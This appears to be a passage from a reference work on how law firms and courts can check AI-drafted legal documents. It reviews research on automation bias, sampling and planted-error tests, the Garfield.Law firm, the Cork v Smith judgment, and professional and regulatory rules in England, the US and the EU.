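Garfield.Law, the AI-driven firm that pursues unpaid debts in England and Wales, does something similar. Co-founder Daniel Long gives the example of an invoice in *Garfield Law*, a 2025 American Arbitration Association podcast. The software shows the user the company number it found on the invoice and whose number it took that to be, and the user can correct it.

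Experiments disagree about whether an AI's explanations make people more careful. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A quotation from the source document is more likely to help than a paragraph of reasoning, since the reviewer can compare it with the draft in seconds.

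To help reviewers find omissions, which quotations don't reveal, software could list every numbered entry in the title register and show where the report deals with each one. An entry with nothing beside it would stand out. No published trial appears to have tested this on legal files.

### Checklists

A checklist works best if each question has a definite answer. "Does the report cover every entry in the charges register?" is more useful than "Have you checked the title?"

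The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a checklist for staff to complete before, during and after operations. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

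One possible explanation is that the first hospitals changed how their teams worked, while some of the Ontario hospitals mainly added a form. A law office can make the same mistake by adding a checklist without changing how its staff review documents. If a conveyancer reads the draft and then ticks 30 boxes from memory, her list records 30 checks that she didn't make. Williams includes checklists among the procedures that legal institutions use in place of evidence about how well the review works.

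The Los Angeles trial doesn't show how much a checklist helps, because both groups had the same one. An office could make it harder to fill in a checklist from memory by asking for specific information, such as the number of entries in the register or the date of the will, instead of a tick.

### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who chose which ingredients to replace to reduce a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing a simulated AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Other groups saw the advice immediately with an explanation.

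Taken together, the three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that busy staff would try to bypass them. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. Recording an answer first didn't lengthen the task, though it may do so for an 80-page lease. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, judging first gave only limited protection because many people later moved towards the AI's wrong assessment.

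For names and sums, software can remove that temptation by comparing the two answers itself. The closest evidence comes from data entry. Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace (2011) asked 195 students to type up 30 data sheets. One group checked its typing by eye against the sheets, and another typed everything twice and resolved any mismatches. The first group left about 30 times as many errors as the second, and did not do significantly better than students who made no check.

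A conveyancer could type the ground rent from the lease into an empty box before the software showed its own figure. The software would accept the entry if the figures matched and make her reopen the lease if they differed. This would take little time for a dozen important fields, but checking a whole report this way would mean writing it by hand, so the method suits facts with short answers. It also fails if she can open the AI draft in another window and copy the figure.

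### Fixed rules that compare documents

Ordinary software can compare the executors' names in the will with those on the probate form, add up the sums in a completion statement, or calculate a deadline from the date of service. The same input always gives the same result. Long says Garfield uses this kind of software, not a language model's judgment, to apply its £10,000 limit and to check whether a debt is too old to pursue.

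In 1998 David Bates and colleagues reported that after a Boston hospital had doctors order drugs by computer, serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%. The system checked some orders for allergies and drug interactions, but it also offered set doses and spared staff from reading bad handwriting, so the checks don't account for the whole improvement.

Rules that raise too many false alarms lose their effect. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a law office, a rule that flags every mismatch between "Jon" and "Jonathan" could train staff to dismiss all warnings, including a warning that two documents name different people.

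Simple tests for impossible values catch very few errors. In Barchard and Pace's experiment, only 0.06% of the errors were blank or outside the permitted range, so nearly all looked plausible. Comparing two documents works better, as long as one is not a copy of the other. The rule a test applies can also be wrong, as it was in the divorce portal.

Fixed rules also handle exceptions poorly. LawFairy, a firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised in February 2026, uses coded rules to assess immigration cases. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the lawyer Sönke Lund as saying that such a system offers "reproducibility and traceability that human practitioners cannot guarantee". He also warned that it might not detect when the facts of a case engage an exception that its rules don't cover.

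### A second AI model as checker

An office can use another model to compare the draft with the sources and list any discrepancies. This costs little, and fatigue doesn't affect the model, however many files it checks. The value of the check depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The test used exam-style questions, so the percentage won't carry over directly to leases, but the finding is a good reason not to treat two models as independent checks.

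Suppose that 100 drafts each contain an error, and that half of the errors come from poor scans that confuse both the drafting model and the checking model. If the checker misses 80% of the errors from poor scans and 10% of the others, it misses 40 of the first 50 and 5 of the other 50, leaving 45. An office that had tested the checker only on clean documents would expect it to miss 10% of all the errors, leaving 10.

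Giving the second model the original scan, instead of the text the first model extracted, removes one shared source of error. Asking it to list every obligation in the lease before it sees the draft may also help it find content missing from the draft. The office still needs to test both models on files with known errors and count how often both fail. Even an accurate second model can do harm if reviewers see its approval and stop opening the lease.

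Garfield also uses a language model to test its software. Long says the model plays a user who may or may not have a small debt to recover, and that the team spends most of its time on testing. Simulated users can try many routes through a claim quickly, but they may not produce the odd contracts or contradictory stories that real clients bring.

### Sending unusual files for fuller review

An office can spend five minutes on a simple freehold and an hour on a difficult lease, instead of ten minutes on every file. Sebastian Jenks, head of commercial at LawFairy, told Thomas that its system flags cases for human input if they depend on matters such as an applicant's credibility.

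A randomised trial of breast screening among 80,033 women in Sweden shows that routing cases by risk can work (Lång et al., 2023). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group.

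The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so routing may explain only part of the improvement. A person still read every image, including those the AI considered low-risk, which is more cautious than letting unflagged files leave the office unread. Researchers could also follow the women to see whether cancers appeared later, but a law firm may never learn that a low-risk file contained an error.

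Routing fails when the software doesn't recognise that a file is unusual. If it misses the clause that makes a lease difficult, it may also classify the lease as simple. An office can guard against this with rules that don't depend on the AI's reading, such as sending every handwritten will or very long lease for full review. The office also needs to check some of the files the software has classified as ordinary.

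### What a random sample can establish

An office can measure its error rate by having a second person review a random sample of finished files. This reviewer should work from the original documents and not see the AI's draft or the first reviewer's notes until she has reached her own conclusions.

Suppose she finds no errors in *n* files. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance would be only 5%:

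**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean files, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Such a sample would be unlikely if the true error rate were much above 1%, but it doesn't show that the office's files are free of errors. Lijo's figure of 352 drafts for a bound of 0.85% follows the same rule.

Finding a few errors raises the bound without making the sample useless.

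| Files re-reviewed | Upper bound if none has an error | If one has an error | If three have errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These figures assume that the second reviewer finds every error. If she finds only 70%, a clean sample of 300 files provides about as much evidence as a perfect review of 210, and the bound rises to 1.4%. The overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one type of file. If only 15 of the 300 files involve long leases and all 15 are clean, the error rate for long leases could still be as high as 18%. An office concerned about long leases should draw a separate sample of them.

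The files must also be chosen at random. The formula doesn't apply if staff pick which ones to submit or a manager selects those that look risky.

### The elusion test: sampling what the software passed over

The elusion test checks the documents that software has rejected as irrelevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers read a random sample of them, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a New York case from 2012, Judge Andrew Peck approved a plan that included a sample of 2,399 rejected documents.

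A conveyancing firm could use the same test on reports that its checking software didn't flag. Suppose the software examines 10,000 reports and flags 1,000, in which reviewers find 60 errors. The firm then re-reviews 300 of the other 9,000 and finds three errors, an elusion rate of 1%. At that rate, the 9,000 would contain about 90 undetected errors, so the flags led reviewers to only 60 of an estimated 150 errors, or 40%. Software can therefore miss most errors even when its elusion rate is as low as 1%.

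The estimate is also rough. Three errors in a sample of 300 could mean about 20 to 260 errors among all the unflagged reports, so the firm may have found between a fifth and three quarters of all errors through the flags. It would need a larger sample to judge how well the tool works.

Williams argues that statistical methods don't apply to documents written by AI, because a generated document is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings".

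Williams is right that a sample can't show whether a particular document is sound. Even if 300 sampled reports were sound, the next one may omit a covenant, and the firm's low average error rate won't help that buyer. But the sample measures the process that produced the reports. Ten thousand title reports produced in one year with the same software, instructions and reviewers are a finite collection, like the documents in a lawsuit, so a firm can use a sample to estimate how many are faulty. Williams himself wants researchers to publish failure rates for each legal task, which also requires counting errors across many documents.

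A firm can use the rate to decide how much checking its reports need, or whether a new version of the software has made them worse. But to find out whether a particular report is right, somebody has to compare it with the title it describes.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish appear in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of errors in a set of files. Suppose reviewers A and B check the same files independently. A finds 30 errors and B finds 24, including 18 that A also found.

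B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If she found the same share of all the errors, her 24 are 60% of the total, which is therefore 40:

**estimated total = A's errors × B's errors ÷ shared errors = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40**

Together, they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain unfound. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If they had found only 15 errors in common, the estimated total would be 48, with nine unfound.

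The method assumes that an error A missed is no harder for B to find than one A caught. That is false if both reviewers trust the AI in the same places. Suppose the files contain 60 errors, of which 40 are wrong names and sums. A finds 30 of those and B finds 24, with 18 found by both, as before. The other 20 are covenants that the AI left out of its reports, and neither reviewer opens the registers to look for them. The formula still gives an estimate of four remaining errors, but there are 24.

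Software researchers have met the same problem and have used these methods to estimate how many faults remain in programs and design documents after several people have inspected them. Lionel Briand and colleagues (2000) found that with too few inspectors, none of the models they evaluated was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low.

An office can reduce the problem by having B work from the sources without the AI's draft. Some errors will still be hard for anyone to catch, and neither reviewer can find a savings account that appears in none of the papers, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

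### Planted test errors

Airports use software called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert and measure their work. While a screener examines X-ray images of real bags, the software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb. Whether she reports it or misses it, the screen then displays a message that it was a test, so she gets the immediate feedback that legal reviewers seldom receive.

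Planting threats also makes targets less rare. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare weapons after short bursts of practice with frequent weapons and immediate feedback. If 0.5% of a law firm's drafts contained an error and the firm planted errors in another 2%, a reviewer would see an error about once in 40 files instead of once in 200. No one has tested whether this would make legal reviewers better at finding real errors.

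It takes many tests to judge an individual reviewer. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) studied airport screeners' records and concluded that scores were reliable only when they combined a large number of projected threats. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but her underlying rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

Good scores on projected images don't prove that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered body searches as well as X-rays, so they measured more than a screener's ability to read an image. Similarly, an office that plants errors only in AI drafts would not learn whether its staff send the right version to the court.

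An office can estimate the share of errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the documents they check, which it can't do by counting complaints. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and also find 210 real ones, there were probably about 300 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 90. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If an office plants misspelt names but its reviewers mostly miss omitted covenants, it will overestimate the share of real errors they catch.

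A false date planted in a probate application could reach the Probate Service, whereas a false gun exists only on the screener's monitor. The safest approach is to plant errors in copies of closed files and mix those copies with the day's work. The software should block anyone from filing a test copy or sending it to a client. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of every planted error and account for each copy at the end of the day.

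If an office does plant test errors in live files, it should keep the correct version in a separate, locked record and release only that version, whether or not the reviewer finds the error. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, reviewers may learn to look for the tests instead of checking the work.

### Garfield.Law and the move towards sampling

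Garfield is a useful case because its founder has said publicly that he expects to stop checking every document. A client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software drafts letters to the debtor and, if necessary, a court claim, and can also apply for default judgment. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, the regulator authorised the firm in March 2025 and agreed to a quiet six-month launch, but the firm had to go public early because journalists found out.

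In its announcement that May, the SRA said it had sought reassurance about how the firm would check the quality of its work. The software can't propose case law, and the client has to approve each step. There would be closer oversight of claims during the launch. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast that the firm also met the regulator every quarter.

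At first Young checked everything himself. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, he said he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. The Law Gazette observed that he could not keep checking every output personally if the business grew quickly. In Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025), Young said sampling would focus on higher-risk work, with technology as a "first sift" and people stepping in only when there was a problem or a question.

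That plan combines routing with a machine checker, and both can miss the same unusual file. The error rate among low-risk documents also can't be estimated from a sample of high-risk ones. To estimate that rate, Garfield would need to add a random sample of documents the sift passed, in effect an elusion test.

The move had not happened by late 2025. After *Mazur*, a ruling on which law firm staff may conduct litigation, Young said that a solicitor still checked each document before it went out. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that he was that solicitor and would recruit more solicitors if the firm produced more documents than he could read. He now described automated checks as an addition to human oversight. He also said that defended claims took the longest to check but made up only about 2–5% of cases, so in nearly all of Garfield's claims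 the defendant would be unlikely to examine the papers.

The same article describes a televised test in which Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared the papers for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and Garfield took less than ten minutes. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which was which, preferred the trainee's papers because they contained more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt" but thought the judge would have to ask quite a few questions. One claim and one assessor can't establish an error rate, but the fault she found was missing content, which a client who checks only what is on the page could easily overlook.

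By April 2026, Young thought that human review might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He told Thomas that lawyers still checked documents that language models had helped to create, but rarely needed to change anything.

He could be right, since a lawyer can introduce mistakes as well as remove them. Suppose that 1% of documents contain an error, and that a lawyer corrects 70% of the faulty ones but adds an error to 1% of the sound ones. In 1,000 documents, she removes seven errors and adds about ten. If 5% of the documents were faulty, she would remove 35 and still add about ten. The argument for removing the lawyer depends on these three rates, and Garfield doesn't appear to have published any of them.

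Those rates can't be worked out from how rarely reviewers make changes. Williams warns that when reviewers accept nearly everything at first reading, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient. We would also expect a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good debt letters to be complacent. Planting errors, or having a solicitor do a second review without seeing the first result, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

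In June 2026 Garfield announced its first win at trial, for a freelance consultant who was owed £7,000. Its software prepared the claim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a barrister argued the case. Robbie (2026) reported that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial, which conflicts with Young's account of how the firm checks its documents. In Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, Young took it as a compliment that the other side's lawyers and the judge had scrutinised the papers without commenting on Garfield's role. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the judgment is unreported, so outsiders can't see what the judge thought of the documents. The case also depended on an oral agreement and was contested, as few of Garfield's claims are.

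The firm said then that users had started more than 600 claims and that it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. That is around ten new claims a week, few enough for one solicitor to keep reading the documents. No public source found for the period since 2025 shows that Garfield has switched to sampling or gives the results of any sample.

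## What the rules require of the person who signs

If Garfield replaces full review with sampling, someone will still be answerable for the documents that nobody read. Professional rules are fairly clear about who that is, but they give much less guidance on how closely that person must check. Of the rules discussed here, only the European Union's AI Act names automation bias.

### Solicitors and licensed conveyancers

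In August 2026 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a formal warning titled *Misuse of AI* (2026). It holds solicitors accountable for their work however they prepared it, and for the work of anyone they supervise. The firm must have an effective system of supervision, and its compliance officer must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules. If a paralegal approves a faulty AI-drafted title report, the regulator can therefore hold the supervising solicitor accountable too, even if that solicitor never opened it.

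The notice is most specific about court submissions. Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, supports the argument, and has a verifiable citation. For work such as probate forms and title reports, which seldom cite cases, solicitors have to provide a competent service with "appropriate human oversight" and a proportionate approach to risk. The SRA deliberately leaves the method to each firm, so a conveyancer can't learn from the notice whether ten minutes is enough to review a long lease.

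It doesn't mention automation bias either. It warns that invented material can look convincing, but doesn't discuss quotas, complacency or whether a reviewer is likely to find an error. The duty to have effective supervision could cover these. A firm that gave one solicitor 600 documents a day would find it hard to call its supervision effective, though the SRA doesn't give this example.

The regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The investigations concern inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The notice mentions reports from senior judges and from solicitors who reported themselves. A judge can report only what reaches a court, so the figure is very weak evidence about AI misuse in title reports.

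Licensed conveyancers have a separate regulator, the CLC, which has published 11 principles on AI. Probate and conveyancing practices, lenders and insurers helped to develop them. *CLC publishes 11 principles for use of AI, with detailed guidance*, in Today's Conveyancer, describes the principles as non-mandatory. A conveyancer who passes a faulty report would have to answer for it under the CLC's ordinary rules. The Law Society's guide, *Generative AI – the essentials*, is also only advice, although a disciplinary panel might ask why a solicitor had ignored it.

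### Ayinde: the duty to check against the source

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister cited invented cases in a housing claim. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, and many of the cases in it didn't exist.

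The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation website, before using them in professional work. The duty covers advice to clients as well as court documents, so it would apply to a title report that misstates the law on extending a lease. It also applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research, just as she would be responsible for relying on a trainee's work.

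This is a more demanding standard than "human oversight" because it specifies what the lawyer should compare the text with. But it concerns statements of law, while most of a routine file is factual, and the court didn't say how a lawyer should check an AI summary for missing facts. It did call on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures to ensure that everyone they are responsible for complies. It said judges in future cases can be expected to ask whether those leaders did so.

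### Cork v Smith: an error in an unopposed application

*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) is the closest published case to the files this reference follows, because nobody opposed the application. An insolvency practitioner, who manages the affairs of failed companies, was moving to another firm, and the applicants asked the court to transfer his cases. Mullen explains that judges handle such requests among their daily electronic paperwork, almost always without a hearing and with no time set aside.

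The draft order would also have released the departing practitioner from liability. The judge, Mullen, asked the applicants' law firm, Pinsent Masons, what power he had to do that for liquidations. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program gave a wording for rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules that appeared to give the court that power. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who can make an application.

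The junior solicitor received repeated warnings from the program to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but the 59 pages of transcripts contain no sign that this was done. A senior associate had once looked for such a power without finding one, but she assumed that her colleague had succeeded. The partner read the draft letter and replied that it looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. Neither of them opened the rule. The letter went to the court nine minutes after the program's last warning.

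Mullen was surprised to learn of a power he had never noticed in rules he knew well, so he looked it up. When he asked for an explanation, the firm sent a second letter, also drafted with AI, which described the invented rule as a summary of several real ones. He could not accept that explanation.

The two supervisors didn't know that AI had written the text, so their mistake is hard to describe as automation bias. They trusted a qualified colleague, and one of them also trusted the other's check. The junior solicitor's reliance on the program looks much more like automation bias, and it continued despite the program's warnings. A conveyancing firm should therefore be cautious about relying on a "please verify" message at the foot of each draft.

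Mullen thought the lack of an opponent called for more care, since nobody else was there to point out an error and the court was "particularly exposed". He thought both supervisors should have checked the rule and that they remained accountable for the junior solicitor's work. He accepted that neither had meant to mislead him. He made no final findings of fact, partly because the junior solicitor had given no evidence. He left the investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had already referred itself. He suggested that a frank explanation and apology in the second letter might have ended the matter.

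The firm's AI policy already required staff to fact-check all outputs and an appropriately qualified person to check client work. On paper, it met the usual description of human oversight. Three solicitors saw the letter, but nobody compared it with a source, which would have taken a few minutes. The judgment leaves open how much checking is enough when the source is an 80-page lease.

### Proposed rules for court documents

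The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), the report makes 15 recommendations, and the committee that writes the court rules still has to consider them. Changes could come in April.

The Council decided against requiring lawyers to declare that they used AI to draft claims and legal arguments. It instead wants the rules to make clear that a specific legal professional must take responsibility for each document, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) reports. This requirement would establish who is answerable for an AI-drafted claim against a debtor. It would not set a standard for how well that person must check the claim, and even the Pressler lawyer could have met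 it.

Witness statements would face a stricter rule, under which a witness of fact would have to declare that AI had neither generated nor influenced the substance of her statement. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that AI can influence a statement by affecting which facts the witness selects or how she evaluates them, even if she writes every word herself. It adds that checking the final text for obvious errors wouldn't by itself settle whether AI had influenced it. This concern is similar to the one about anchoring, though the rule is meant to preserve the witness's own account. Statements that lawyers sign on procedural matters would be exempt.

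The proposals would change the civil rules, so they would affect default judgments more than the other two files. Ordinary probate applications follow separate rules, and HM Land Registry isn't a court.

Judges have adopted a stricter policy for their own work. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) requires a judge to review, verify and approve every AI output she uses, and makes her fully accountable for it, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Judges therefore cannot check only a sample. But the statement puts the duty on the "judicial office holder", and court staff enter many default judgments without one.

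### United States: a reasonable inquiry

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, must sign every court filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies that she believes its factual claims have evidentiary support and its legal arguments have a proper basis. She also certifies that she formed this belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so good faith without that inquiry doesn't satisfy the rule.

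In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a financial penalty against a company that had apparently made an honest mistake. Business Guides published directories containing deliberate errors so that it could identify copiers. It accused a competitor of copying ten of them, and its president signed a sworn application for an urgent court order. A judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. A creditor who relied on an AI summary could face a similar argument if a quick look at the account statement would have revealed the wrong balance.

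What counts as reasonable depends partly on how much time the signer had and whether she had to rely on her client for the facts. A lawyer with an urgent deadline can cite both factors. A lawyer who is short of time only because she accepted too many files has a weaker excuse. In debt cases, she may also have to satisfy the separate test of meaningful attorney involvement.

Enforcement of Rule 11 depends heavily on opponents. The other side normally serves a motion for sanctions and gives the signer 21 days to withdraw the faulty paper. A judge can also act on her own initiative, but when the defendant hasn't responded, she would have to notice the problem herself. Most debt and probate cases are in state courts, which have their own signature rules.

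The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, warns against uncritical reliance on AI and says that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. It isn't binding, though state regulators may draw on it. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts wouldn't necessarily have to read them all if she had already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

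The opinion provides the clearest support in any of these rules for testing a tool on a sample. Comparing the summaries with the contracts would also reveal omissions, since the lawyer would have read the contracts. But the opinion doesn't specify how large the sample should be. Even if 20 summaries contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The opinion also allows that good experience with a tool can justify less checking. That is reasonable if the lawyer has measured the tool's accuracy, but otherwise it encourages complacency.

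Under Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, which took effect in September 2025, a court that lets its staff use generative AI must have a policy requiring them to take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors. If the Los Angeles court adopts the default judgment assistant, its staff would have to take those steps. The rule does not settle whether four minutes a case is enough time to do so.

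### European Union: awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

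The duty covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. A tool that a judge used to assess whether a creditor had proved a debt would probably be covered. A conveyancing firm's drafting tool probably wouldn't, because the firm isn't a judicial authority. It is less clear whether the duty applies when private professionals do a court's work, as notaries do when they handle estates in Austria.

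Even a system in one of the listed areas can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment, and poses no significant risk. The Act's examples of such tasks include sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicate applications. The exemption makes sense for software that flags an empty box on a probate form. It is more doubtful for software that selects which applications a clerk should read closely, because if the clerk seldom reads the rest, the sorting determines how much scrutiny each application gets.

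In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine Article 14 and point out that the Act requires developers to make awareness of the bias possible, but doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can inspect a training certificate or an on-screen warning, but can't easily establish whether an overseer was aware of the risk when she approved a particular file, or whether awareness would have changed her decision.

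They also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The developer bears most of the duty, but automation bias depends heavily on the setting in which people use the system. A developer can put a quotation beside each recommendation, but the court decides whether a clerk handles 20 cases a day or 200. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Standards could then require a test of reviewers' performance, which would be easier to enforce than a requirement about their state of mind.

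None of this applies yet. The EU has postponed the duties for systems in these listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act isn't part of the law of England and Wales.

### Negligence: whether a short check was reasonable

A disciplinary case can punish a lawyer, but a buyer who has lost money because of a faulty report would usually sue the firm for negligence. *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026), from the barristers' set Gatehouse Chambers, treats a new kind of negligence claim over AI as inevitable after *Cork v Smith*. There is little direct legal authority so far. Pratt's *Lawyers using AI* (2026) discusses an English legal taskforce's statement on liability for AI harms. The statement was still a draft in March.

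English courts ask whether the lawyer did what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. Common practice is good evidence of that standard, but not conclusive. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), lawyers in Hong Kong followed the usual local method of completing a property purchase. They paid the seller's solicitor before receiving the documents, and he disappeared with the money. The Privy Council still held that the lawyers had been negligent, because the risk was foreseeable and simple precautions would have avoided it. If every conveyancing firm began approving AI summaries after two minutes, a court could similarly find them all careless.

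A high volume of work isn't a complete defence to negligence either. In *Procter v Raleys* (2015), a law firm used standard letters and questionnaires to handle large numbers of injured miners' compensation claims. One client never claimed for the help he needed with household tasks. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence because the firm should have made sure he understood what he could claim. That claim was missing from a standardised file, and the firm could have discovered the omission by speaking to him.

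Courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. English judges consider similar factors without doing the calculation, but the formula helps to show the trade-off.

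Under the same assumptions as before, Lijo's formula implies that a two-minute check finds 33% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%. For 100 files, the longer check takes 800 more minutes. If 5% of drafts contain an error, it catches about 2.7 more errors, or one for every 300 extra minutes. If a reviewer's time costs £60 an hour, each additional error caught costs about £300. The longer check would be worthwhile if an average missed error cost the client more than that. A misspelt name might cost less, but an undisclosed covenant could easily cost more.

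The same reasoning applies to sampling, except that the client sues over her own file, which may not have been in the sample. The firm could still argue that it had chosen a well-tested tool and measured its results, especially if it had sampled enough files of the type in dispute. Poor results could instead help the client by showing that the firm knew of the risk.

The client also has to prove that the mistake caused her loss. If she would have bought the house at the same price after reading about the covenant, she may recover little or nothing. A firm can therefore check badly for years without facing many successful claims.

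### What insurers can ask

Solicitors' firms in England and Wales must carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients' claims. To protect clients, the SRA's minimum terms permit only a short list of exclusions, and careless use of AI isn't on it. The insurer also can't cancel the cover because the firm failed to mention its AI tools. An insurer worried about automation bias therefore has to act mainly through the premium, the excess and the questions it asks before renewal.

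Lawyers in most American states have no such guarantee, because few states make this insurance compulsory. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drew up a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. A lawyer whose policy has such an exclusion might have to pay for an AI error herself.

Insurers typically want to know which tools a firm uses, what it uses them for, whether it has a policy and who checks the output. *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), by Weightmans, a law firm that advises insurers, recommends that insurers review how the law firms they hire to defend claims govern their use of AI. Pinsent Masons could have given reassuring answers to most of the usual questions before *Cork v Smith*. An insurer would learn more by asking how many files each reviewer approves in a day and what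 share of planted errors she catches.

### Responsibility for a task that people may not be able to do

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. In his view, the promise of a human check then makes a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency can adopt the system and, when something goes wrong, blame the employee who was supposed to be watching it.

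The English divorce cases illustrate the danger, although they involved ordinary software. A judge's name on each order suggested that the judge had considered the case individually. Judges had no time to do so, and disciplining them would not have fixed the portal.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it was suitable and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. A law firm is unlikely to need public approval for its drafting software, but a regulator could ask it for the same evidence, much as the SRA sought reassurance about quality checks before authorising Garfield.

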